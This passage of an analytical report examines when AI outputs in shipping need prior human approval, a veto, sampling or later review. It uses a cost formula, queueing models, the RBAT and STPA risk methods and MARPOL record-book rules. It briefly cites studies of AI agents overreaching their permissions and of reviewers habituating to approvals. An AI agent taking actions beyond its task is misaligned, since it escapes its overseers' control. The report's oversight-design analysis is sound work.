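A shipping company in this position should look for better evidence, such as readings from a second sensor, before it adds a human approval step, though the law may require that approval anyway.

### The cost rule

Where these questions leave the choice open, a company can compare what approval saves with what it costs. Prior consent pays when:

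e·d·L > (1 − e)·f·M + c + w

On the left, e is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, d is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from an error that gets through. Their product is the average saving per output, including those in which the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

The right side shows the costs. The chance that a reviewer rejects a correct output is f, and M is the resulting loss. The factor 1 − e is included because only correct outputs can be wrongly rejected. The reviewer's time, converted to money, is c, and w is the cost of the delay while the output waits.

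The rule comes from comparing the average cost of an output with and without a gate. Without a gate, the cost is e·L. With one, it is e·(1 − d)·L for the errors that the reviewer misses, plus the cost of wrong rejections, time and delay. Subtracting one total from the other gives the inequality above.

The comparison is between prior approval and no check at all. If the output would otherwise be reviewed next week, L should include only the extra loss that approval today would prevent. That extra loss is close to zero for an error that does no harm for a month and is easy to fix, which is why later review suits so much office work.

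The losses from rejecting sound AI outputs are easy to overlook. *RESCUE* (2026) examined robots with a monitor that raises an alarm when a task seems to be failing, so that the robot can stop and start again. In one set of tasks the monitor detected 88% of failures. But stopping on every alarm would have been worthwhile only if false alarms occurred in no more than about 1% of successful runs, and they occurred in 7.25%. Similarly, a captain who rejects sound speed advice wastes fuel, and a manager who rejects a sound charter loses the business.

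*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the expected cost of delayed action as the difference in expected value between the best action now and the best action later. This cost can stay near zero for hours and then rise within seconds, so a single estimate rarely suits a whole voyage.

### Three examples with illustrative figures

The figures below are illustrative. They come from no fleet's records, and a company would have to replace them with its own.

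| Symbol | Meaning | Oil-transfer entry | Internal port summary | Evasive action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | Share of AI outputs that are wrong | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| d | Share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| L | Loss from an error that passes | $5,000 | $30 | $10 million |
| f | Chance of rejecting a good output | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| M | Loss from rejecting a good output | $20 | $10 | $4 million |
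| c | Reviewer's time | $10 | $8 | Near zero |
| w | Cost of delay | $1 | $2 | $1 million |
| e·d·L | **What approval saves** | $80 | $1.50 | $250,000 |
| (1 − e)·f·M + c + w | **What approval costs** | About $11 | About $10 | About $1.08 million |

The oil-transfer entry is the one from the engine room, where the software gets one draft in fifty wrong. The $5,000 is an average across wrong entries, most of which would never cause trouble, though a few could lead to a detained ship or a prosecution. Approval saves about $69 per entry if the engineer measures the tank. If she only glances at the draft, her time might cost $1, but she might catch only 5% of errors, and the net saving would fall below $3. She has to sign either way, so the company can use the calculation to decide how much checking to pay for.

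The port summary gives office staff the expected waiting times, public holidays and agent's telephone number at the next port. The software is wrong five times as often here as in the oil record, yet approving each summary would cost about seven times what it saved. A mistake typically means half an hour of telephone calls for somebody. Checking one summary in twenty afterwards would cost about 40 cents per summary, and would show whether the errors were getting worse. If someone wants to copy the summary into a message to the charterer or use it to plan the ship's arrival, it should be approved first, because the loss from an error is larger.

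In the evasive action, another ship has turned unexpectedly and an autonomous navigation system proposes a hard turn to starboard. An operator would need perhaps 25 seconds to understand the situation and approve or reject the turn. If that wait raises the chance of a $10 million collision by ten percentage points, the delay alone costs $1 million on average, four times what the operator's check would save.

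High stakes alone therefore don't determine whether an output needs approval first. If the same system had proposed the same turn ten minutes earlier, the delay would have cost almost nothing, and approval would have saved about $174,000 with the other figures unchanged. Approval can also be worthwhile when the stakes are small. If an email program chooses the wrong recipient once in a hundred messages and each mistake costs $200, a quick check that catches half the mistakes saves an average of $1 per message and costs a few cents. The main argument against requiring such a cheap check is approval fatigue.

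When there is no time to get approval first, a veto may work if the person has long enough to use it. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that people need more than 20 seconds to take over even in simplified situations. It also cites a study in which supervisors' results depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond. A ten-second veto window would therefore offer very little protection.

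The other option is a fallback that people have approved in advance. Christensen and colleagues built a trial version for a small vessel. When a monitor reports something unusual, an AI model receives a camera image with several short paths drawn on the water. An earlier step has already limited these paths to open water, and the model picks a cautious one or keeps the vessel where it is. It can't alter the voyage plan, and an operator ashore can take control at any time with a joystick. They tested it on 40 harbour scenes, and models that answered in under ten seconds kept most of the slower models' understanding of the scene. Ten seconds is still too slow for some emergencies, which conventional collision avoidance would have to handle.

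In this arrangement, people give approval before the voyage, when they have time to debate which manoeuvres are safe. During the emergency, they supervise the system and can override it. IMO's MASS Code is similar. The master approves the voyage plan beforehand, but the code does not mention separate approval for each collision-avoidance action. It specifies timely action and a simple, independent means of taking control immediately.

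### Risk methods already used in shipping

Ship designers already have methods for deciding how much protection a dangerous function needs. The MASS Code refers them to several, including the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) hired DNV to develop RBAT. DNV is a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. According to EMSA, without specific rules, each flag state (the country that registers a ship) was left to interpret safety in its own way, and a shared tool would make those judgments more consistent.

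*The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) sets out 19 steps. The analyst lists what the automation does, assumes it fails at a bad moment, and rates the worst credible outcome if nothing intervenes. The scale for people runs from one minor injury to several deaths, and a separate scale for delay runs from under two hours to more than 60 days. The analyst then estimates how often the ship meets the conditions that make the failure dangerous, and counts the independent safeguards that could stop it.

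The result is a low, medium or high risk. A low risk needs no further work. The designer must reduce a medium risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and may take cost into account, but must reduce a high risk regardless of cost.

RBAT is strict about human checks. A person counts as a safeguard only if they can notice the problem, make sense of it, choose a response and carry it out. The same person can count again only if a separate source of information would also reveal the problem. In one worked example, an autonomous ship has no valid voyage plan and could run aground. Kvinnesland and colleagues consider three safeguards:

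- The navigation system turns away or holds position when the collision and grounding avoidance system detects danger.
- An operator ashore spots the danger on a camera, radar or chart.
- The chart display sounds a grounding alarm for the operator, and the ship holds position if the operator does not react in time.

They give no credit for the alarm, because a single fault might disable both the alarm and the avoidance system. By the same reasoning, the master of *Royal Majesty* would not have counted as a second check on the ship's position.

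RBAT involves a much more careful assessment of whether a check is independent than the cost rule does, but it treats the catch rate as a yes-or-no judgment. The analyst also chooses between active supervision, where a person watches continuously, and passive supervision, where a person responds to alarms. Active supervision suits failures that leave little time to respond, because the operator already understands the situation when something goes wrong. RBAT is meant for ship functions such as steering, so it would be awkward to use for deciding who should read a draft contract.

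STPA comes from the engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, who describe it in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). An analyst begins with the losses to avoid, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. The analyst then considers how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing, be the wrong thing to do, come at the wrong time, last too long, or stop too soon.

An approval is also a command, so an analyst can apply STPA to the gate itself. The engineer could fail to approve a correct entry before an inspector arrives, approve a wrong one, or correct a figure after the software has already sent it to the charterer. Each of these errors has a different remedy, and the last needs a change to the software rather than more care from the engineer. The cost rule would not reveal any of them. However, STPA produces no probabilities and cannot show whether a gate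 is worth a quarter of an hour of an engineer's time. RBAT, which EMSA (2024) describes as a system-theoretical approach organised around a ship's functions, belongs partly to the same tradition but also ranks the risks.

Classification societies adjust their scrutiny to the risk. The Indian Register of Shipping (IRClass, 2026) describes an approval process that ranges from studying documents and simulations to testing on board and auditing the system in service. This process approves the system, not its individual outputs, so a fully certified lookout aid can still mislabel a fishing boat.

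Bureau Veritas, a French classification society, grades automation in its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) from A0, where people do everything, to A4, where the system acts alone and informs the operator only in an emergency. At A2, the system's decisions need the operator's explicit approval. At A3 they don't, but the system always informs the operator of them. The guidelines also grade human oversight, and the two grades must be compatible. A grade of A2 doesn't always come with a described approval step, however. One example gives A2 to a system that informs the operator when it has found corrosion, but doesn't mention approval.

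The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026) proposes international standards for AI in navigation and communication equipment, but only for AI with a safety function. It says that many administrative, monitoring and optimisation uses pose little or no risk to safety and security. That limit is reasonable for a safety regulator, but a shipping company needs a wider test, because a badly drafted clause can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars without injuring anyone.

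### Where the rule is weak

Nobody knows the error rate of a new system, but the company can calculate the rate below which approval is no longer worthwhile. In the oil-transfer example, with the other figures unchanged, that rate is about 0.28%, or one wrong draft in roughly 360. The company then only has to judge whether the software could be worse than that. The engineers would have to check about 1,070 drafts in a row without finding an error before the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.28%.

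An AI system's past performance may be a poor guide to its future performance. In RBAT's standard method, Kvinnesland and colleagues don't estimate the probability of software faults, because a fault can be present from the first day and stay hidden until particular circumstances trigger it. They concentrate on what would limit the damage. Anil Kumar Korupoju, a surveyor at IRClass, warns in Cyprus Shipping News' *Why AI in maritime safety requires class discipline* that AI systems usually get worse gradually instead of failing outright, which creates a false sense of safety. IRClass therefore reassesses a system after a significant update, a change in its operating conditions or a material drop in performance. A company should redo its own estimate whenever one of these happens.

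Rare catastrophes are harder to deal with. Suppose an error would cost $500 million, and a second officer would catch half of such errors at a cost of $500 per check. If the AI makes the error once in a million outputs, each check prevents an average of $250 in losses, so it isn't worth doing. If the AI makes the error once in ten thousand outputs, each check prevents an average of $25,000 in losses. No company will have enough records to tell these two rates apart, so the decision would depend on a guess about the error rate.

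One response is to set a minimum standard as well as minimising average cost. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) studies how much checking skill an organisation should keep among its people in case the automation becomes unavailable. An organisation that minimises expected loss gives little weight to an unlikely interruption, even if it would do as much harm as a likely one. A minimum standard requires enough skill to be available when the interruption comes. In the study's model, such a standard added about 15% to costs with the most informative checking tool. It added nothing with two less informative tools, because the cheapest policy already kept enough skilled people.

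A shipping company could apply the same idea by never letting an unchecked AI output set a loaded tanker's course through shallow water, regardless of the average. It could meet that standard by adding reviewers, delaying the departure, suspending the service or bringing in an independent expert.

The rule also treats each output separately, but ships often share software. If an update made the logbook program count one type of transfer twice on 100 ships, the error rate for the whole year might still be 2%, but it would be 100% for that type of transfer until somebody noticed. The losses would occur at the same time, and an inspector who found the error on one ship would have good reason to check the other 99. Kvinnesland and colleagues point out that even two GPS-based systems with different designs may fail in the same way, because their designers worked from similar requirements.

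The best time to require approval is before the update reaches the fleet. A $10,000 trial on a few ships costs $100 per ship across a fleet of 100, and it can reveal an error that a hundred engineers would otherwise have to catch separately. The company also needs to be able to restore the previous version, which IRClass requires of the systems it approves.

People can also be a shared weakness. An operator ashore who supervises two ships entering port at the same time may be a good safeguard for either ship alone but a poor one for both. Kvinnesland and colleagues suggest staggering the arrivals, or designing the safeguards so that none depends on continuous watching.

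Legal duties don't belong in the calculation. If the law requires an engineer's signature, it is still required when it costs more than the likely fine for leaving it out. L can also omit losses to the people who suffer most. If software wrongly rejects a seafarer for a job, the company may lose almost nothing, because it has other candidates, while the seafarer loses months of wages. A company can try to include such losses, but it is safer to treat legal duties, threats to life and decisions about someone's livelihood as limits that apply before any comparison of costs.

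### Routing by the model's own confidence

A company may be able to have people check only some of its AI outputs. Many AI models attach a confidence score to each output, and the software can send low-scoring outputs to a person and let the rest through. This works well if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 95% of the outputs scored at 95% are right.

Suppose software matches 1,000 spare-parts requests to catalogue numbers and gets 20 wrong. Each error costs $500, each check costs about $11, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. Reviewing everything would save an average of $8 per request, which is less than the cost of a check. But if the 200 requests with the lowest scores contain 16 of the errors, their error rate is 8%, and checking them saves an average of $32 per request. The other 800 have an error rate of 0.5%, so checking them would save only $2 per request.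 The company should review the 200 and accept the other 800 without review. Reviewers are also likely to be more attentive when about one request in 12 is wrong instead of one in 50.

The loss from an error still matters more than the score. If these were oil-record entries at $5,000 per error, each check on a high-scoring entry would save $20 on average, so all 1,000 would be worth checking.

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes a mathematical method for choosing which yes-or-no decisions to refer to a person. The automation first estimates how likely each answer is. It then selects cases based on the penalty for a wrong decision, the penalty for each referral, and how often the person detects real problems and raises false alarms. Those two rates vary with the person's workload, so referring one more case can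 make the person worse at judging all the others.

Confidence routing fails when the model is wrong and its score is high. The misleading tank gauge, for example, gave the software a plausible number, with nothing to lower its score. Bureau Veritas calls an error without any alert or detectable anomaly a silent failure. It also warns about inputs that differ greatly from the training data, and about hallucinations, which are false content that a model often presents with high confidence. Its guidelines exclude language models, which write text such as letters and summaries, so a company can't use them to decide how far to trust a language model's score. If a language model writes that it is 95% sure, someone has to test that statement like any other output.

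Scores are also least reliable in the conditions where a ship most needs them. According to the European Commission's proposal, an AI system may work well in the situations it was trained on and fail in extreme weather, with degraded sensors or near an unfamiliar type of vessel. A safer design also requires review for reasons that don't depend on the model. The software could send an entry for review whenever readings from two instruments conflict, the quantity is unusually large, or the ship is using a new sensor.

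The company should also check some high-scoring outputs at random, though it will find errors slowly. A 5% sample of the 800 spare-parts requests is 40 requests, which has less than a one-in-five chance of including any of the four errors. Several months of samples without errors may mean that the scores are good, or that the samples are too small to show otherwise.

### Sorting common outputs

The table applies the procedure to outputs that many companies already have or could soon buy. The arrangements are starting points, and an output can move to another group if there is a change in who uses it or how quickly they use it.

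| AI output | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about a nearby vessel | Decision support | The officer can compare it with the radar and the view outside, and a confirmation click would add nothing |
| Advice on speed or route within the approved plan | Decision support | The officer has time to compare it with the actual sea and can ignore it at little cost |
| Suggested date for a machinery overhaul | Decision support | An engineer can inspect the machine before changing the schedule |
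| Change to the voyage plan | Prior consent | The master is responsible, and there is usually time to check the new route on a proper chart |
| Oil Record Book entry | Prior consent | An officer must sign, and can measure the tank |
| Clause in a charter party | Prior consent | The company can't easily undo it after signing, and the agreed terms provide something to check it against |
| Clearing a possible sanctions match | Prior consent | A wrong clearance may surface only after the company has paid or loaded the cargo |
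| Rejecting a seafarer for a job | Prior consent | The seafarer bears most of the harm, and may never learn that there was an error |
| Evasive action with seconds left | Veto if there is time to use it, otherwise a fallback approved in advance | Waiting for consent costs more than the check saves |
| Small changes in engine power within limits the captain has set | Veto | They are frequent and reversible, and the captain can take back control |
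| Reorder of cheap, common spares | Veto | The order can wait until evening, and a buyer can cancel anything odd |
| Internal port summary | Review after the fact | Errors are cheap, and the people who use the summary tend to find them |
| Reminder that a crew certificate will soon expire | Review after the fact | A needless reminder does little harm, but staff should also check a sample of people who received none |

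## What approval costs in time, and when a check can be relaxed

An engineer needs a few minutes to measure a tank before signing one oil-record entry. If a company wants the same care for hundreds of outputs a week, people who already have full days must do the checks, and the drafts wait until somebody is free.

### How long people spend checking

Thetius, a research firm, and Marcura, which makes the contract-review tool described earlier, surveyed maritime professionals in 2026 for a report called *Earning Trust: AI in Maritime*. Most of the results below come from *Maritime Uses AI Every Day*, a press release that Marcura wrote and The Maritime Executive published. The two figures on policies come from *From Advice to Action* (Yagnamurthy, 2026).

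| Survey result | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Use AI every day | 63% |
| Spend at least an hour a week checking or correcting AI output | 55% |
| Spend five hours a week or more on it | Almost 20% |
| Say AI saves them time overall, after counting the checking | 85% |
| Put their trust in AI output at the midpoint of a five-point scale | 57% |
| Would always check an AI recommendation before an important business decision | 70% |
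| Would check much less, or stop, once an output had proved reliable | 47% |
| Want a named person to stay accountable for commercial decisions | 80% |
| Say their organisation uses, pilots or plans AI that takes actions | 72% |
| Say their governance is ready for such AI | 15% |
| Have a formal AI policy | 35% |
| Have an AI policy that people follow | 25% |

Marcura sells AI tools, including the sanctions and ownership screening advertised on its *Maritime Compliance* page, so it gains if customers decide they can safely check less. Yagnamurthy is one of its senior vice presidents. The survey does include unflattering numbers, such as the 15%. The 72% includes organisations that have only made plans, so it is easy to overinterpret.

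The 85% figure should be treated with more caution because respondents were judging their own savings. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, cite research showing that workers systematically overstate such gains, and that AI speeds up one person's work while adding to the load of whoever handles it next. A chartering manager who drafts letters twice as fast may honestly report a saving while a colleague in the claims department spends longer dealing with the problems those letters cause.

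Checking takes most people little time. One hour is 2.5% of a 40-hour week, though five hours is 12.5%. *Using LLM-generated draft replies to support human experts*, a case study of maritime specialists answering enquiries from outside their organisation, found that the AI drafts improved efficiency and made the language more consistent, but the specialists often had to correct them for accuracy and relevance.

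Marcura's *Beyond the Hype*, the survey's predecessor, drew on just over 130 responses in 2025 and is the source of the 11% figure for AI policies given earlier. The 35% figure for 2026 suggests that policies have spread, but the questions differed, and a sample of 130 is too small for a precise comparison.

Officers at sea have less time for extra checking than most office staff. DNV's *Making emissions data verification manageable at scale* says that ships in European waters now face four sets of emissions reporting obligations. These add to the logs, checklists and port papers that crews already complete. TheSeaNation's *Ambition Up, Readiness Lagging* reports that seafarers surveyed in the Eastern Mediterranean still name fatigue as their leading safety concern.

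When crews have too much to do, their records can become inaccurate. *A Culture of Adjustment* (Baumler, Bhatia and Kitada, 2020), a World Maritime University study, found that seafarers commonly altered their records of work and rest to appear to comply with the rules. Checking twenty AI drafts a day at three minutes each would take an officer an hour. On a ship with no spare hour, that time will come out of rest, maintenance or the checks themselves, and the records may not show which.

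### How a gate becomes a bottleneck

Suppose one person in a shipping office approves AI drafts and can review 20 an hour, or one every three minutes on average. If 15 drafts arrive each hour, the reviewer has spare capacity, but each draft still spends an average of 12 minutes waiting and being reviewed. If 19 arrive each hour, that average rises to an hour.

These figures come from a standard formula in queueing theory. The average time at the gate, in hours, is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of drafts the reviewer can clear in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. With 15 arrivals, the average is 1/(20 − 15), or 12 minutes. With 19, it is 1/(20 − 19), or one hour. The formula assumes one reviewer, drafts that arrive at random and independently, and review times that follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It gives a long-run average, so a queue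 that starts empty in the morning takes a while to reach these averages.

The delay grows so fast because the reviewer can't use idle minutes to check drafts that haven't arrived yet. When six drafts arrive together, the reviewer needs spare time afterwards to catch up. At 15 drafts an hour, a quarter of the reviewer's time is free, but at 19 only a twentieth is. At 20 there is none, and the backlog grows without limit even though drafts arrive no faster, on average, than the reviewer can check them. Delays in real offices may be longer than the formula predicts, because ships tend to send their daily reports at around the same time.

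Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general version, in which the average wait before a review begins is:

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² measures how much review times vary. It is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 in the example above. The formula shows that a few very slow cases can lengthen the queue for everyone, even if the average review gets faster.

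For example, suppose staff write 15 routine letters an hour by hand, and each takes exactly 3.2 minutes. A letter waits 6.4 minutes on average before anybody starts on it. The company then buys software that drafts the letters. Checking a draft takes only 2.4 minutes, but one draft in a hundred contains an error that later takes the same staff an hour to correct. The average time per letter falls to 3 minutes, so a manager who looked only at that figure would call the software a success, but the average wait rises to about 22 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap the variance wedge.

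A reviewer can shorten a long queue by spending less time on each draft. If someone who receives 19 drafts an hour cuts the average check from three minutes to two, the time a draft spends in review drops from an hour to under six minutes. The people waiting will immediately notice the shorter delay, but not the errors that the third minute would have caught. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is a rational response to congestion, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. The reviewer approves more of the drafts that look fairly safe without checking them, and spends less time checking the risky ones.

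Whether the shorter check saves time depends on how long the errors it misses take to fix. Suppose that 5% of drafts are wrong, and that a three-minute check catches 80% of the errors while a two-minute check catches half. Over 100 drafts, the shorter check saves 100 minutes but misses 1.5 more errors. It therefore loses time overall if an average error takes more than about 67 minutes to fix. A wrong invoice or cargo figure can easily take that long, but someone other than the checker often fixes it, months later.

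### Ways to cut the load

The most direct remedy is to produce fewer drafts. *Flow-by-Flow (2026)* argues that review becomes a formality once the volume of material stays above what reviewers can handle, and that organisations should limit what enters the queue. It cites two computer science conferences in 2025, where about one in twenty accepted papers contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented and peer reviewers had missed. Conferences can't easily limit submissions, but a shipping company can set its own software to draft a letter only when someone asks for one. Staff would then sometimes have to start from a blank page.

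It can also remove gates where the cost comparison in the previous section favours doing so, or let users write standing rules about what needs no approval. Such rules are easy to write too broadly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach? (2026)* compared them with case-by-case approval of an AI agent's actions. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach, meaning actions beyond what the task called for. Only 16 participants were in the group that wrote rules, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. Anthropic found the same problem in programmers' ordinary work, where 43% of active command-line users of Claude Code had approved rules that looked limited but in practice allowed almost any command. On a ship, a rule that lets software reorder any spare part under $500 would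 also let it order the same part forty times.

Grouping approvals keeps the person involved but interrupts them less. An engineer who reviews the day's oil transfers on one page each evening can see whether the quantities add up across the tanks, which is hard to do one entry at a time. She may also read a full page more carefully than single entries, as Claude Code's users seem to do with plans. But the entries are recorded later, so an inspector who boards at noon will find the morning's transfers missing from the book. A single button that approves thirty entries would lose most of the benefit, so the engineer should be able to hold back one entry and sign the rest.

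With sampling, most outputs take effect at once and a person checks a random share of them later. Checking one in ten would cut the reviewer's load from 19 drafts an hour to about two and eliminate the queue. But errors in the unchecked outputs go uncorrected, and the company is slower to notice a fault. Suppose a fault raises the error rate to 10%, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors in the sample. On average, the software will produce about 167 outputs, 17 of them wrong, before the reviewer catches the first error. The company can accept that for port summaries but not for payments. The sample also has to be random, because a reviewer who picks the interesting cases will learn little about the rest.

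A deadline with a safe default limits how long a draft can wait. For instance, if nobody approves a payment by five o'clock, the software cancels the draft and the agent waits another day. Silence has to count as refusal, or drafts would go ahead unless the reviewer vetoed them. But doing nothing is sometimes harmful. A notice that the company must send within a contractual time limit shouldn't lapse because the reviewer was away, and a ship about to collide needs a different arrangement.

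The last option is a second tier of review for hard cases. Suppose 95% of the 19 drafts an hour take two minutes each to check and the other 5% take 22. One reviewer handling everything would average three minutes per check, but with the queue, each draft would take about an hour and a half to clear review. If the hard drafts go to a senior colleague instead, the easy ones clear in about three and a half minutes and the hard ones in under half an hour. Any second reviewer would shorten the queue about as much, but with a separate tier the senior colleague sees every hard draft, roughly one an hour, and none of the easy ones. HKU's *The Verification Shift* (2026) similarly advises firms to direct scarce expertise to the outputs where errors would cost most, and not to treat checking as a junior task.

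However, a person or a system has to sort the drafts first, and an error in a draft that looks easy will never reach the expert. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* notes Microsoft's argument that AI agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Impact is usually the safer basis for sorting, since a company can set a limit on the money or oil involved without asking the model how sure it is. Some companies use a second AI system for the first tier of review. MIT Sloan reports that researchers consider this a "tempting shortcut", with particular risks when both systems share the same assumptions. HKU finds it more promising where the correct answer can be defined precisely. By that standard, software could reliably check whether tank totals add up, but would be less reliable at judging whether a letter concedes too much to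 a charterer.

### When a clean record justifies less checking

Nearly half of respondents to the Thetius and Marcura survey would check much less, or stop checking, once an output had proved reliable. Yagnamurthy recommends testing reliability on real cases for each task instead of assuming it for a whole system. This takes more cases than most people would guess.

If a system gets a share p of its outputs wrong, the chance that n independent outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, which is close to 3/n. After 300 correct outputs in a row, a company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, because a small trial without side effects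 can make a drug look safer than it is.

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share d of the errors, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p·d)ⁿ, and the limit rises to about 3/(n·d). For example, if reviewers catch 60% of errors and find none in 300 outputs, the limit on the error rate is about 1.7%.

| Outputs with no error found | Limit if reviewers catch every error | If they catch 60% | If they catch 14% |
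|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 21% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.7% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.7% |

Both of the lower catch rates are plausible. In the permissions study, people who approved actions case by case refused about 60% of the overreaching ones they saw. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught just under 14% of the dangerous commands. A company that has never measured its reviewers' catch rate doesn't know which column applies to it.

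The oil-record example required 1,070 clean entries if engineers caught every error. At the example's catch rate of 80%, the number rises to about 1,340. A ship that made three such entries a week would need more than eight years to collect them. Twenty ships could do it in about five months, but only if their equipment and working conditions were similar enough for one ship's record to be evidence about another's.

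The outputs must also be independent, and on a ship they often aren't. If 300 entries come from ten voyages, and the gauge was either right or wrong throughout each voyage, the company effectively has ten observations. The limit is then about 26% instead of 1%. Real records usually fall between these extremes, so it helps to collect them from different ships, crews and sea conditions.

A company should decide in advance how many outputs to review before relaxing the check, and count all the errors among them. If it instead waits for 300 clean outputs in a row and restarts the count after each error, software that gets 1% of its outputs wrong will eventually pass, on average after about 1,940 outputs, even if reviewers miss nothing. With a fixed count of 300, one error gives an upper limit of about 1.6% on the error rate, and two give about 2.1%, again assuming that reviewers catch everything.

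A long history of approvals is much weaker evidence that a check can be relaxed than a history of careful checks. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI agents, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. *Habituation at the Gate (2026)*, a study of people reviewing code written by AI agents, found that 65% of reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points became more likely to approve. The effort they put into comments suggested habit more than well-founded trust. But people don't always pay less attention when they give software more freedom. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

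Review times can help tell the two apart. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when the work gets more complicated. If an engineer approves oil transfers in four seconds each, those approvals shouldn't count towards the 300. The company would do better to run a fixed-length trial in which engineers measure every tank, and to plant some errors in a training copy to estimate what share they catch.

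If the trial goes well, and no law or contract requires the approval, the company can switch from requiring approval beforehand to checking a random sample. If it stopped all checks, it would also stop collecting evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI to keep their skills. An engineer who writes a few entries a month from her own measurements, before seeing the software's version, would get that practice and give the company an independent comparison.

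### What should bring the check back

A clean record applies only to the software, equipment and work that produced it. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the 300 earlier outputs came from a different system, so the count for the affected tasks should restart from zero. Running the new version on saved cases with known answers can shorten the wait. This shows whether the update has broken something that used to work, but not how the software handles situations the saved cases don't include.

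A new trade can have the same effect without any change to the software. A contract tool that did well on dry-bulk charters may misread a tanker charter, which uses different standard forms, and speed advice that suited a tropical route may be poor in ice. Reiner (2026), in *AI at Sea*, notes that sensor drift, missing values, inconsistent naming and different operating profiles can affect the reliability of a system that passed its laboratory tests. Full checks should therefore resume when a ship gets a new gauge, when an old one fails calibration, or when two instruments start to disagree. They should also resume when people start using an output for something more serious, such as sending an internal estimate to a charterer.

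Other problems come without warning, so the company needs to decide in advance what will bring back full approval. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A shipping office could check 40 random outputs a month and restore full approval if it finds two errors. If the true error rate is 1%, this would happen by chance in about 6% of months. At a rate of 10%, the office would find at least two errors within the month about 92% of the time if reviewers caught every error, but only 70% of the time if they caught 60% of them. Acting on a single error would detect trouble sooner, but would also bring back full approval in a third of the months when the rate was still 1%. A single mistake should still be enough if it could injure someone or lead to a prosecution.

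Restoring a check also brings back its workload. An office that gets 19 drafts an hour and samples one in ten reads about two an hour, but when it returns to full approval it must read all 19. If an update reaches every ship at once, reviewers will have the longest queue, and the strongest reason to hurry, just when the software is least familiar. Updating a few ships at a time keeps the number of drafts manageable for the reviewers.

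## Machine-drafted entries in official ship records

After 1,000 outputs without an error, a company might reasonably stop checking every internal summary, but it couldn't drop the signature from an oil record, because international rules require one. It can only choose how software prepares the entry and what the officer looks at before signing.

### Why a person signs

Governments make ships' crews record what they do with oil, garbage and ballast water because nobody ashore can watch a ship pump oily water into the sea at night. Governments also send inspectors to compare these records with the tanks and equipment. MARPOL, the main international convention on pollution from ships, requires an Oil Record Book on every oil tanker of 150 gross tonnage or more and every other ship of 400 or more. The crew must keep the book ready for inspection and preserve it for three years after the last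 entry.

An inspector in port may copy an entry and have the master certify the copy. According to AMSA's *Oil Record Book Part I* (2023), the copy is then admissible in court "as evidence of the facts stated in the entry". The signature on the original entry links those facts to somebody who was in charge at the time and can answer questions about them. The 1954 convention on oil pollution, which predates MARPOL and is reproduced in the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, already required the officers in charge and the master to sign each page.

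Tank gauges, temperature changes and oil clinging to tank walls all limit the accuracy of the quantities in the Oil Record Book, according to its introduction. Readers therefore expect small discrepancies, which makes a software error of the same size hard to notice.

| Record | Who signs the entry | Who signs or verifies afterwards | Timing of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil Record Book | Officer or officers in charge of the operation | Master, for each completed page or group of electronic entries | Without delay |
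| Ballast Water Record Book | Officer in charge of the operation | Master, for each completed page or group of electronic entries | Without delay |
| Garbage Record Book | Officer in charge, on the date of the discharge or incineration | Master, for each completed page or group of electronic entries | Promptly |
| Hours of rest | The seafarer | Master, or someone the master authorises | Daily hours, on a standard form |

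These deadlines limit how far a company can group approvals to save time. An engineer who reviews the day's drafts together each evening can still sign the garbage entries on the required date, but not if she waits until morning. For oil and ballast water entries, "without delay" may rule out even an evening review.

Amendments to MARPOL have allowed approved electronic record books since October 2020. The amendments, which appear in the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Use of Electronic Record Books* (2020), let the master sign a group of electronic entries instead of a page. The length of a paper page limits how many entries each signature covers, but the amendments set no maximum size for a group.

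### From draft to verified entry

IMO's *Guidelines for the Use of Electronic Record Books under MARPOL* (2019), also known as resolution MEPC.312(74), describe how an entry should move through the system. Flag states must take them into account when they approve a product. The steps are:

1. The officer logs in with a personal identifier and password, and fills in the entry.
2. The system saves the entry only if it is complete. It should refuse a discharge of garbage at sea, for example, if the latitude and longitude are missing.
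3. The saved entry appears as "pending" or "awaiting verification", and the system reminds the master to look at it.
4. The master verifies one or more entries by supplying an additional credential at that moment, such as a second password or a fingerprint. The status changes to "verified".
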